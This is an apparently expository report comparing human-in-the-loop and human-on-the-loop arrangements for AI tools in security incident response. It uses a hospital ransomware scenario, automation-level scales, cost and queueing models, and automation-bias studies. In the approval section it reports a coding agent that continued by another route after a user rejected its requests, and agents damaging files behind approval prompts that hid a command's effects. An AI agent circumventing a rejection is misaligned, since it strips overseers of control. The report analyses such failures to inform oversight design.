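# Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop AI decision support in high-stakes incident response

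## What the two arrangements are and where the terms come from

Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop are two ways of dividing authority between an AI tool and the person who works with it. With a human in the loop, the tool recommends an action, which goes ahead only if the person approves it. With a human on the loop, the tool acts by itself while the person supervises and can veto, stop or reverse its actions. A third term, human-out-of-the-loop, describes a tool that acts with nobody able to intervene in time. The terms are used in fields where people must make consequential decisions quickly with a machine's help, such as aviation, military command, emergency dispatch and network security.

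Network defence is a good example of why the choice is difficult. A few extra minutes may let an intruder reach more machines, but a tool that cuts off a harmless machine stops whatever work people were doing on it.

### How a security team handles an incident

Incident response means noticing an attack, limiting the damage and getting systems running again. Larger organisations assign it to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches their systems, sorts alerts and starts the response.

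For that team, an incident usually begins with an alert, a notice from a monitoring product that something looks wrong, such as a login from an unusual place. An analyst then does triage, deciding which alerts deserve attention, and many turn out to be false. Investigation establishes what happened, which machines and accounts the intruder has touched, and how the intruder got in. Containment limits the spread, for instance by isolating a machine from the network or disabling an account. In recovery, the team restores the affected systems and returns them to service.

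*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) divides SOC staff into four tiers. Tier 1 analysts monitor incoming alerts, triage them and escalate those they cannot resolve. Tier 2 investigates and contains incidents. Tier 3 hunts for intruders that alerts have missed, examines malware (malicious software) and tunes the detection rules. Tier 4 handles policy and compliance, and makes the high-level decisions in incidents such as ransomware outbreaks.

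These people use several products that are commonly known by their acronyms. A SIEM (security information and event management system) collects logs from across the organisation and raises alerts when they match its rules. EDR (endpoint detection and response) software watches individual computers and can isolate them. A SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform runs playbooks, which are scripts of if-then steps, so a SOC can act automatically without recent AI. For example, a playbook for malicious email might remove the message from every mailbox, block the sender and open a ticket without an analyst's involvement.

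What an AI tool adds is judgement about cases that the author of a playbook did not foresee. Mohsin and colleagues complain that predefined rules often fail to adapt when an attack follows a new pattern. In the workflows they propose, AI has something to do at every step:

- It scores alerts by severity and groups related ones into a single candidate incident.
- During triage it can dismiss alerts that it classifies as false.
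- During investigation it reconstructs the attacker's path and drafts a summary.
- For containment it proposes isolating a machine or locking an account, or does so itself.
- In recovery it restores systems and writes the report.

Some newer tools are AI agents, which plan and carry out actions through other software and are usually built on a large language model.

This added judgement makes human oversight harder to arrange. A team can read a playbook line by line before switching it on. It can test an AI tool on past incidents, but it can only check the tool's conclusion about a new incident at the time or afterwards.

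### One night at a hospital

Suppose that at 03:00 an AI tool detects signs that ransomware is about to run from a hospital's file server. Ransomware is malware that encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. An administrator's account has logged in from a machine it has never used, deleted the server's backup copies and placed an unknown program in a shared folder. The tool recommends isolating the server, which means blocking all its network traffic except a channel to the security team. The wards and the pharmacy keep working documents on that server. Isolation may save the hospital weeks of disruption if the tool is right, but if it is wrong, the night staff lose access to their files for no reason, a case of wrongful containment.

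With the analyst in the loop, the recommendation appears on her screen at 03:00 and waits for her approval. The server stays connected while she reads the evidence, looks up the account and telephones the administrator, who does not answer. She approves at 03:12, and the system disconnects the server seconds later. If she had been busy with another alert or away from her desk, the server would have stayed connected until she could respond.

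With the analyst on the loop, the tool posts a notice at 03:00 that it will isolate the server at 03:02. She can cancel during those two minutes, called the veto window, or the server goes offline. The designers could also have left out the window, so that the tool isolates the server at once and tells her afterwards. She could then only reconnect it. If the administrator was replacing the backup system that night and nobody had told the SOC, the wards would lose their documents until the analyst noticed the mistake, confirmed it, and reversed the isolation.

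The times are invented, but the structure is general, and one test sorts the arrangements: what happens if the human does nothing?

| If the analyst does nothing | The attack is real | The alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | The ransomware runs | The server keeps working |
| On the loop | The tool isolates the server | The wards lose their files until someone reverses the isolation |

A human-out-of-the-loop arrangement gives the same results as the bottom row, except that an analyst who tried to intervene would have been too late. It differs from a human-on-the-loop arrangement in whether a person who acted could still have changed the outcome.

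The test is based on a tool's behaviour, so its result can contradict the product's label. A tool with an "approve" button puts its user on the loop if it goes ahead anyway after five minutes of silence. A supervisor's dashboard keeps its user in the loop if the tool holds every action until somebody clicks. If the veto window is shorter than the time it takes to read the notice, the analyst is out of the loop, at least until she can reverse the action.

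### The ten levels and the four stages

Engineers made much the same distinction decades ago, while working on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles, especially their sensors and mechanical arms. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) write in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that nobody at the time of the report could build a fully autonomous machine for such a demanding environment, so Sheridan and Verplank suggested levels of automation as a way to get some of the benefits of full autonomy. They also suggested supervisory control, in which a person hands tasks to one or more machines and then monitors them.

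Later writers mostly reproduce the levels in a shortened form, which runs roughly as follows.

| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | No action |
| 2–4 | Lists all the options (2), narrows them to a few (3), or suggests one (4) | No action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | No action |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
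| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The action goes ahead |
| 8–9 | Acts, and informs the person only on request (8) or at its own discretion (9) | The action goes ahead, perhaps without the person ever learning of it |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | The action goes ahead |

The boundary between the two arrangements falls between level 5, the hospital's approval step, and level 6, its veto window. Level 7, where the tool acts and then tells the analyst, is harder to place because the scale does not account for whether an action is reversible, which matters a great deal in containment. If the tool isolates a server, the analyst is still on the loop because she learns about it immediately and can undo it, but if the tool wipes the server before telling her, she is out of the loop.

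The shortening also changed level 6. In the original table, as Johnson and colleagues reproduce it, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it", while the condensed list allows only a "restricted time to veto". Giving a supervisor two minutes at 03:00 fits the condensed wording much better than the original. Johnson and colleagues also note that Sheridan and Verplank left stopping an action out of the elementary functions they used to build their levels: requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the person about it. Level 6 plainly needs a function for stopping an action.

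A more basic limit is in the original table's title, which restricts the levels to "a single elemental decisive step". Johnson and colleagues object that researchers went on to apply them to whole systems and teams, and they quote Sheridan's later remark that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. This matters in incident response because each step can have its own arrangement, and the hospital's night contains dozens of steps, from sorting the first alert to restoring the last file. A SOC might let its tool isolate ordinary laptops without approval but require approval for servers, so whether it "has a human in the loop" depends on the action.

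Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, dealt with part of this by splitting the work into four types of function, each with its own level of automation. The stages are:

1. acquiring information,
2. analysing it,
3. deciding what to do, and
4. carrying out the action.

Under either arrangement, the hospital's tool does nearly all of the information gathering and analysis. It collects the logs and connects the strange login with the deleted backups. It also selects isolation as the response. The arrangements differ in how that response is authorised. With the analyst in the loop, the investigation can be almost fully automatic, but she still decides whether to go ahead. Once she approves, the software can carry out the isolation without further help.

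That separation is not clean. Johnson and colleagues point out that whoever gathers the options can also filter them, and that a person with no other way of knowing the options may hold less power than the scale implies. An analyst who sees only the tool's summary has formal authority over the server but depends on the tool for her picture of it. This can lead to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid when it is wrong or to miss what it fails to flag. Triage raises a similar problem. If the tool dismisses an alert as false at 02:40, no recommendation reaches the approval step. A hospital can therefore keep a person in the loop for every isolation while no one reviews the alerts the tool dismisses.

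The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs in which automation leaves operators with a lot of responsibility and very little to do. An analyst on the loop is in this position when there are few incidents to handle.

### Consent and exception in the cockpit

Aviation researchers use the terms "management by consent" and "management by exception", which correspond closely to in the loop (level 5) and on the loop (level 6). Under management by consent, the automation cannot act until the pilot explicitly agrees. Under management by exception, it can initiate actions on its own, and the pilot steps in to object.

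*Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, compared attitudes to consent, exception and full automation. The pilots strongly preferred consent, most often citing control. Their preference moved towards exception when time pressure and workload were high and when the task was not critical. Most (78.2%) also reported that automation had surprised them.

These are opinions about automation, so they don't show which strategy produces fewer errors, but they do show that pilots think the choice depends on circumstances. The hospital's situation that night doesn't clearly favor either strategy, because the time pressure favors management by exception but isolating a server that wards depend on is a critical task.

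### In, on and out of the loop in weapons policy

The "loop" terms became prominent through military drones and autonomous weapons. In its 2009 plan for unmanned aircraft through 2047, the US Air Force predicted that people would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions, rather than "in the loop" as before. In a 2012 Human Rights Watch report, Bonnie Docherty set out the three categories that many later writers repeat. With a human in the loop, a person must initiate the weapon's action; with a human on the loop, a person may stop it; and with a human out of the loop, no human action is involved.

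The US Department of Defense adopted similar distinctions in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued in November 2012. The department revised it in January 2023, and that version was still in force in spring 2026. The directive defines three categories that match the loop terms. A semi-autonomous weapon (in the loop) engages only targets that a human operator has selected. A human-supervised autonomous weapon (on the loop) allows operators to monitor an engagement and halt it. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, which commentators equate with out of the loop.

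The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, although people often report that it does. According to a 2018 US government paper, "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and can vary with the weapon, the kind of warfare and even between functions of one system. Human judgement here covers how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and it need not involve manual control.

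The department supplemented that flexible standard with firmer procedures. Developers must test covered systems in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. A system that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must break off or get further input from an operator. If its operating state changes, for example through machine learning, it must undergo testing again. Senior officials must also approve covered systems before formal development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

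The directive does not bind a SOC. It expressly excludes cyberspace capabilities, so even a military network defender who borrows its terms does so by analogy. The analogy also has a weakness, because a person can be in the loop when selecting a target and have no control a second later. The semi-autonomous category includes "fire and forget" missiles, which need no further human input once a person has picked the target and launched them. An analyst who approves a twenty-step playbook with one click may be in much the same position, unless the software lets her stop it partway through.

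### Conflicting uses of the terms

Outside weapons policy, "human-in-the-loop" has taken on other meanings that don't concern who authorises an action during a crisis. In simulation, it means that a real person takes part in the exercise, as a trainee pilot does in a flight simulator. In machine learning, it often means that people help to build a model, for instance by labelling its training data.

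The terms' shifting meanings within cyber defence cause more trouble, because the competing senses there concern authorisation. Mohsin and colleagues treat human-in-the-loop as a quantity. They assign a system an autonomy value *A* between 0 and 1 and define human involvement as *H* = 1 − *A*, so every system short of complete autonomy has some human involvement and counts as in-the-loop. They then list human-on-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop among three "levels" of human-in-the-loop. Their five-level autonomy scale adds to the confusion by placing Level 2, where the software waits for explicit approval before critical actions, under on-the-loop. The heading for Level 3 says "human-in-the-loop", but the description below it has analysts supervising automatic actions and calls this human-on-the-loop.

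The same Level 3 allows supervision by "periodic review", so "on the loop" can also describe a person who reads about an action after its effects are over. An organisation that gives its analysts a working veto and one that only sends them a weekly log could therefore both report that they keep a human on the loop.

Human-factors researchers also use "out of the loop" in a sense that is easy to misread. The out-of-the-loop performance problem is the loss of awareness and skill that makes a supervisor slow or wrong when taking over from automation. It describes the person's condition rather than their formal role, so it can affect someone who is formally on the loop.

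This report uses the terms in their narrow senses and applies them to one action at a time. A person is in the loop for an action that waits for her approval, on the loop for one that will proceed without her but that she can veto, stop or reverse in time, and out of the loop for any other. An analyst who arrives at 09:00 and reads that the tool isolated the file server at 03:02 was not on the loop for that isolation, because by the time she could reconnect the server, the night shift had already gone without its files.

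## What waiting for approval costs when an attack is moving

The hospital's analyst took 12 minutes to approve isolating the file server. Whether that was too slow depends on what an intruder can do in that time, and most published figures on this come from companies that sell incident response.

### How fast intruders move

The usual measure of an attack's speed is breakout time, which the security company CrowdStrike (2026) defines as the time between an intruder's initial access and their move to another system. Isolating one computer may end the incident before breakout, but afterwards the team has to find every machine the intruder has reached.

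CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* puts the average breakout time for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. In one intrusion, data theft began within four minutes of initial access. The average was 48 minutes in 2024 and 98 minutes in 2021, according to Kiteworks' *CrowdStrike Drops Its 2026 Global Threat Report* (2026), a vendor's blog post. CrowdStrike calls the change from 2024 to 2025 a 65% increase in speed, which means a 40% fall in the time available.

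CrowdStrike's announcement gives an average but not the median, the number of intrusions, or how the average was calculated. A few slow intrusions can raise an average a lot, so the typical intruder may well have needed less than 29 minutes.

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, but gives no breakout time. It does report the time to "hand-off", when one criminal group breaks in and passes its access to another, which then runs the ransomware or steals the data. The median time from initial access to hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's preferred malware during the original infection, so there is little left to hand over.

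The 22-second figure applies to hand-offs, which occurred in 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 4% in 2022, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Hand-offs matter more for ransomware. Kutscher reports that attackers got in through an earlier compromise in 30% of ransomware operations, double the share in 2024.

Google Cloud (2026) goes further than the evidence when it tells public-sector customers that the 22-second hand-off makes human-speed triage obsolete. No analyst can act within 22 seconds, but she has to act before the encryption or theft that follows the hand-off, and the 22-second figure doesn't measure how long that takes. Kutscher's own, narrower advice is to treat routine malware alerts as urgent and clean up the infection before the second group starts working by hand.

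Other intruders move slowly. Mandiant's median dwell time, the time an intruder spends on a network before being detected, rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025. For espionage and for North Korean workers who obtain remote IT jobs under false identities, the median was 122 days. Mandiant attributes the overall rise largely to these long-running cases, in which intruders often hide in devices at the network's edge that lack the usual monitoring. A 15-minute approval delay matters little against an intruder who has been on the network for months. In 48% of Mandiant's investigations, the organisation did not find the first evidence itself, so the harmful delay was in noticing the attack rather than in approving a response.

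Both companies draw their figures from their own cases, which involve the customers they protect, the victims who called them in and the criminals they track. Neither company's cases are a random sample of attacks, and it's hard to say whether the selection raises or lowers the averages. Both companies also sell products that become more attractive as attackers get faster. The figures are good evidence that some intrusions move too fast for any human reviewer, but much weaker evidence of how common those intrusions are.

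### Whether AI has shortened these times

CrowdStrike attributes the faster breakouts to AI and reports that attackers who use AI increased their activity by 89% in 2025. One of its examples is a criminal group it calls PUNK SPIDER, which used AI-generated scripts to steal credentials faster and erase forensic evidence. Such scripts plausibly save time, but CrowdStrike does not compare breakout times with and without AI in its announcement. The increase in activity also doesn't show that AI made any individual attacker faster.

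Kutscher is more cautious. He describes malware that queries language models while it runs, and a credential stealer that looks for AI tools on the victim's machine and uses them to search for configuration files. But he does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and says the vast majority of successful intrusions still come from human and systemic failures. He attributes the 22-second hand-off to criminals installing each other's malware in advance, which does not require AI.

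The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, government guidance from May 2026, claims instead that AI shortens the time between the discovery of a software vulnerability and its exploitation, which leaves defenders with less warning. Kutscher estimates that attackers now exploit vulnerabilities, on average, a week before the patch comes out. The time between discovery and exploitation comes before the break-in, so shortening it does not by itself reduce the minutes an analyst has once an intruder is inside. But she may well face more intrusions as a result, which also matters for approval.

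There is therefore little evidence that AI has already cut the time available for approval, and all of these figures describe 2025 or earlier. A security team would still be unwise to plan on always having 29 minutes, because the average has fallen so far since 2021.

### Comparing a person with an automatic response

Speed is only half of the comparison, since an instant response to a false alarm does instant harm. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, offer a way to weigh the two. Their criterion uses expected value, the average result over many cases, to decide whether a person or a machine should detect and respond to failures. It needs:

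- the probability that a failure has really occurred,
- the chance that each candidate misses a real failure,
- the chance that each candidate raises a false alarm, and
- the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions.

In its simplest form, where right decisions cost nothing, a comparison of this kind gives each candidate an expected cost of

*p* × (chance of a miss) × (cost of a miss) + (1 − *p*) × (chance of a false alarm) × (cost of a false alarm),

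where *p* is the probability of a real failure. The candidate with the lower total gets the job. A person who misses more failures than the machine can still win by raising fewer false alarms, provided that false alarms are expensive or real failures are rare.

These inputs leave out time, but one can account for delay by counting a correct decision that arrives too late as a miss.

### The hospital server in numbers

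The figures in the following example are invented, except for the breakout time, which is close to CrowdStrike's average. The tool has just recommended isolating the file server.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the alert is real | 0.9 or 0.1 |
| *L* | Loss if the attacker moves before containment | $500,000 |
| *B* | Mean breakout time | 30 minutes |
| *T* | Approval delay | 15 minutes, then 2 |
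| *s* | Chance that the reviewer approves a real case | 0.95 |
| *f* | Chance that the reviewer approves a false case | 0.3 |
| *D* | Cost of wrongful containment | Left open |

Suppose that breakout times follow an exponential distribution, in which the attacker is equally likely to move in any given minute, however long they have already waited. The chance that they have not moved after *T* minutes is then e^(−*T*/*B*), or 61% after 15 minutes. With the analyst in the loop, the hospital escapes the loss only if she approves and the attacker is still on the first machine, which happens in 0.95 × 0.61, or 58%, of real attacks. A false alarm costs the hospital *D* only when she wrongly approves it. The expected loss is

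*p*·*L*·(1 − *s*·e^(−*T*/*B*)) + (1 − *p*)·*f*·*D*.

On the loop, in the version where the tool acts at once, it stops every real attack and also isolates the server on every false alarm. The expected loss is simply

(1 − *p*)·*D*.

Approval is the better arrangement when the first total is smaller than the second, which rearranges to

*D* > [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × *L* × (1 − *s*·e^(−*T*/*B*)) / (1 − *f*).

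| Chance that the alert is real | Approval takes | Approval pays if wrongful isolation costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 15 minutes | about $2.7 million |
| 90% | 2 minutes | about $715,000 |
| 10% | 15 minutes | about $34,000 |
| 10% | 2 minutes | about $8,800 |

Out of ten alerts at *p* = 0.9, nine are real, and the reviewer's delays and mistakes cost an average of $212,000 on each of those, or $1.9 million altogether. She has a 70% chance of preventing the one wrongful isolation, so her review is worthwhile only if a wrongful isolation costs more than $2.7 million, over five times the loss from the attack itself. Cutting off a file server by mistake would rarely be that expensive, though stopping equipment that keeps patients alive might be.

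At *p* = 0.1, only one of the ten alerts is real, so the approval step costs $212,000 once. The reviewer prevents 70% of the nine wrongful isolations, or 6.3 of them, so approval breaks even when each wrongful isolation costs about $34,000 ($212,000 / 6.3). If she decides in two minutes, the attacker has moved by then in only 6% of real cases. That lowers the cost of approval on the one real attack to about $56,000 and the break-even point to $8,800.

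The alert's reliability matters much more here than the reviewer's speed. Lowering the reliability from 90% to 10% divides the threshold by 81, while shortening the review from 15 minutes to two divides it by a little under four.

Even a good tool can have a value of 10%. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of cockpit alerts, when hazards are rare, a designer who insists on missing few of them has to accept many false alarms. If one in every thousand events a tool examines is an attack, and the tool flags 99% of attacks and 1% of harmless events, only 9% of its alerts will be real. The hospital's combination of a strange login, deleted backups and an unknown program is presumably much stronger evidence than one of those alerts, but a tool that isolates servers because of the login alone could easily be in the bottom half of the table.

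In the low-probability case, with *D* at $100,000 and *p* at 0.1, the expected loss per alert is $90,000 with automatic isolation, about $48,000 with the 15-minute approval step, and $50,000 if the alert is ignored. Nearly all of the reviewer's advantage over the tool therefore comes from leaving the server connected, which a higher alert threshold could also achieve. A reviewer who takes two minutes lowers the expected loss to about $33,000, which neither automatic isolation nor ignoring the alert can match.

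### What the model leaves out

The exponential distribution is convenient but may be badly wrong. If half of all intruders moved after one minute and the other half after 59, the mean would still be 30 minutes, but a reviewer who took 15 minutes would do as well as one who took two. Both would be too late for the fast half and in time for the slow half. Money spent on cutting approval from 15 minutes to two would be wasted, whereas the exponential model predicts a large benefit. Mandiant's mixture of 22-second hand-offs and months-long espionage suggests that attackers do differ this much, and a hospital can't learn from a published average which kind it faces.

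The exponential model also ignores the time that passed before the alert. CrowdStrike measures from initial access, so if a tool takes ten minutes to notice the intruder, a third of the average time has already passed. Under the model, an attacker who has not moved after ten minutes still needs another 30 minutes on average. A real intruder who spent those ten minutes collecting passwords is probably closer to moving.

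Treating *L* as a single loss at the moment of breakout is also crude. An intruder who reaches a second machine has not yet encrypted anything, and late containment can still save most of the network, so the model overestimates the loss from waiting in those cases. It underestimates the loss when the damage comes before breakout, as in the four-minute data theft CrowdStrike reported. In the hospital's case, ransomware that starts on the file server can encrypt the wards' documents without spreading to another machine. Kutscher also reports that ransomware groups now attack backups and the systems that manage virtual machines to prevent recovery, which would make *L* larger for a hospital that delays.

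The on-the-loop formula leaves out the human supervisor. If the tool gives her two minutes to veto an action, the expected loss takes the same form as under approval, with *T* equal to two minutes and *s* and *f* as the shares of real and false cases that she lets through. If nobody reads the notice or request, both shares are 1 on the loop and 0 in the loop. An unread veto notice is therefore worse than letting the tool act at once, because the delay in containment costs about $32,000 per real attack and prevents no mistakes. An unread approval request costs the full $500,000 per real attack but prevents every wrongful isolation. The supervisor can also reconnect a wrongly isolated server, so *D* depends on how quickly somebody notices the error.

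A simulation of a nuclear reactor emergency suggests that giving operators time to veto an action can still be faster than letting automation act first. In *Adaptive Automation*, Inagaki (2003) describes how he and two colleagues simulated the emergency procedure for a burst steam-generator tube. They compared approval before action, a limited time to veto, and action followed by a report to the operator, while varying the reliability of the people and the automation. The veto arrangement had the shortest expected completion time, while acting first and reporting afterwards put the least mental workload on the operator. Because the study simulated only one procedure, its relevance to a SOC is limited to showing that less human involvement shouldn't be assumed to be always faster.

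The model also treats *s* and *f* as fixed properties of the reviewer, when in practice they depend on the tool. The cockpit study warns of a "cry-wolf effect", in which frequent false alarms lead people to ignore automated advice. If that happens in a SOC, *s* falls along with *p*, and the reviewer's advantage at *p* = 0.1 is smaller than the table implies. *Systems with Human Monitors*, a mathematical analysis of alarms that a person then checks, concludes that the usual practice of setting a threshold for the alarm's best performance alone does not give the best performance from the alarm and the person together. So a hospital can't predict how well a vendor's tuned detector and an analyst will work together just by multiplying their separate error rates.

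Finally, under expected value, a small chance of catastrophe counts the same as a frequent nuisance with the same average harm. A hospital may reasonably weigh them differently if one of the outcomes could close its emergency department. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss decision criteria other than expected value.

### Why approval slows down under load

The approval delay covers everything between the tool's recommendation and the reviewer's decision, including time when nobody is reviewing it. Sasha Slankamenac, an AI specialist at Dariel, told IT-Online that an analyst can spend most of an hour gathering information before making a judgement. This is a practitioner's estimate, not a measurement. If it is right, an approval step without AI assistance would take closer to 60 minutes than 15, and under the exponential assumption the attacker would move first in 86% of real cases. An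 AI tool that collects the evidence can remove much of that hour, but Slankamenac notes that a team can automate the whole investigation and still have to wait for one person to approve the response.

Cases queue for that person as customers queue for the only open till in a shop. Inagaki recounts that in 1978 Walden and Rouse modelled a pilot's monitoring work in a similar way, as a single-server queue in which events on the aircraft's systems arrive as customers. The simplest such model, known as M/M/1, assumes that cases arrive at random, that review times follow an exponential distribution, and that one reviewer takes the cases in order. If λ cases arrive per hour and the reviewer could finish μ per hour, the mean turnaround, including both the wait and the review, is 1/(μ − λ) hours.

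A reviewer who averages five minutes per case could finish 12 an hour. The last column below uses the same 30-minute mean breakout time as before and doesn't account for her mistakes.

| Cases per hour | Share of time she is busy | Mean turnaround | Chance that her decision comes before the attacker moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 7 minutes | 82% |
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes | 75% |
| 10 | 83% | 30 minutes | 50% |
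| 11 | 92% | 60 minutes | 33% |

In every row, the review takes five minutes and the rest of the turnaround is waiting. Going from six cases an hour to ten increases her workload by only two-thirds but triples the turnaround, because random arrivals bunch together and she has little idle time to catch up. At ten an hour, the mean turnaround equals the mean breakout time, so it is even odds whether she decides before the attacker breaks out. The approval step is then not much use against fast attacks, though a manager might see that she is idle for a sixth of her shift and conclude that she has capacity to spare. At 12 an hour or more, the backlog keeps growing.

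In the hospital model, with *p* at 0.1, going from six to ten cases an hour raises the cost at which approval becomes worthwhile from about $23,000 to about $42,000. A reviewer can keep her turnaround short by hurrying, but then *s* and *f* are likely to get worse. She can also handle urgent cases first. Walden and Rouse's pilot did something similar, dropping the monitoring task whenever a large flying error needed correction. In a SOC, this works only if the tool ranks the cases correctly, and it makes less urgent cases wait longer.

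Reducing staff at night lengthens the wait for approval by more than the drop in headcount suggests. With ten cases an hour and two reviewers sharing one queue, the mean turnaround is about six minutes. If one reviewer goes home at midnight and cases keep arriving at the same rate, it rises to 30 minutes. Many smaller organisations have nobody at the desk at night and rely on someone on call. If that person takes 25 minutes to wake up, log in and find the case, and another five to review it, the attacker has moved before the decision in 63% of real cases, even with no queue. Intruders can choose when to attack, so the average daytime delay is a poor guide to the delay they will face.

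Simultaneous incidents violate the model's assumption that cases arrive independently. An intruder who gets into a dozen machines at once may produce a dozen isolation requests in the same minute. At five minutes each, the reviewer decides the last one after an hour, and the average request waits over half an hour for its decision, even if the queue was empty beforehand. If she recognises that the requests are related, she could save time by approving them as a group, but she would examine each machine less closely.

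The Australian Signals Directorate suggests using AI as surge capacity in this situation, to triage alerts and run several response playbooks in parallel across concurrent incidents while people keep oversight of high-impact decisions. If six of the ten hourly cases in the queue are minor enough for the tool to handle alone, leaving the reviewer four, the mean turnaround falls from 30 minutes to seven and a half. However, those four are likely to be the difficult ones. If they take her ten minutes each instead of five, the mean turnaround is back at 30 minutes.

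## How approval before action works and how well approvers catch errors

In the hospital model, the analyst has a 70% chance of stopping a wrongful isolation. That figure was invented, and the case for an approval step depends heavily on it, because a reviewer who rarely catches false alarms mostly adds delay. Experiments with pilots, students and programmers suggest that 70% is often too high.

### From request to decision

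At 03:00 the analyst receives a request with a proposed action, the reasons for it and perhaps a confidence score. A useful request also lists the action's effects, such as which wards will lose their documents and how long reconnection would take, but software often leaves these out. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of file damage by AI agents, links 31 of 290 reports to approval prompts that showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking prompt to run a setup script lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

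The analyst then has to check the tool's claims against a source the tool did not write, such as the raw login record, the hospital's calendar of planned maintenance, or a phone call with the administrator. If the tool misread a log, its summary repeats the mistake. She can confirm in seconds that the backups are gone. But she may not be able to tell, before the attacker moves, whether somebody deleted them maliciously, so she could confirm every fact in the request and still approve a wrongful isolation.

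She has up to four choices:

- Approve. Some coding agents let the user approve one action or grant wider permission for a session or longer, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests. Wider permission removes the later approval steps, so the user is no longer in the loop for those actions.
- Edit. The analyst might disable the administrator's account and leave the server connected. This costs less if the alarm is false, but she is now designing a response herself, at 03:00, that the tool has not assessed.
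- Reject. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, only for the agent to continue by another approach, and could not tell whether it still respected the intended boundary. A rejection therefore needs to block the outcome as well as the particular command.
- Ask. She could ask whether the account has ever used that machine before. The answer takes time and comes from the same tool, so it helps mainly if it leads her to a record she can inspect.

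If she does not respond, the software can keep the request open, let it expire or pass it to somebody else. If it acts without her response, the system is human-on-the-loop, not human-in-the-loop. A request left open can become outdated. By 03:40 the ransomware may have reached a second server, or the administrator may have answered a colleague's call and explained everything. In either case, an approval based on the 03:00 evidence would authorise the wrong action. The software can recheck the conditions before acting and, if they have changed, send another request.

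### Following wrong advice and missing what the tool missed

Automation bias leads people to make commission errors, in which they follow an aid's wrong advice, and omission errors, in which they miss something the aid did not flag. An approval step can catch only the tool's false alarms, because an attack that the tool overlooks generates no approval request.

The psychologist Linda Skitka studied both errors with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. *Automation*, her final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching gauges and a map, and pressed buttons when certain events occurred. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students with the aid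 knew that it could be wrong and that their other instruments were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed only 0.18. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided group 65% accuracy on these events, but 2.44 misses out of six means 59%.) Aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They still responded correctly to about 89% of all events, against 84% for students without the aid, because its help on the other 88 events outweighed the errors it caused.

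In the hospital model, the cost at which approval becomes worthwhile would double if the reviewer approved 65% of false cases instead of 30%. For the alert with a 10% chance of being real and a 15-minute review, it would rise from about $34,000 to $68,000. The comparison is loose, because the students were working for course credit and pressing buttons while holding a joystick, whereas an analyst has minutes to think and a professional reason to care. But expertise does not remove the problem. Skitka reports that a companion study also found automation bias in two-person crews of pilots.

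In *Effects of imperfect automation on decision making in a simulated command and control task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had eighteen participants make timed decisions about which unit should engage which enemy target, using aids that were right either 60% or 80% of the time. Some aids recommended a decision, while another only organised the relevant information. Reliable automation sped up decisions. When the 80% aids were wrong, the ones that recommended a decision reduced accuracy more than the one that only organised information. At 60% reliability, both kinds of aid harmed performance.

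The study had only 18 participants, so the evidence is modest. The authors advise designers who cannot guarantee reliable recommendations to give people information and a way to inspect the raw data. For the hospital, that would mean showing the analyst the strange login and the deleted backups without the word "isolate", and accepting that she may take longer to decide.

### Consenting to more than one realises

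A reviewer can also agree with the advice but misunderstand what the machine will do once she approves it. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested this with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each pilot flew eight simulated descents while responding to clearances, which are instructions from air traffic controllers. Every descent contained a conflict that should have led the pilot to refuse or intervene.

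The conflicts were of two kinds, defined in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999). In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is acceptable, but in carrying it out the automation does too little, too much or something different from what the pilot expects.

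Pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts and were most likely to miss those where the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor feedback from the systems and to the pilots' difficulty predicting what the systems would do next.

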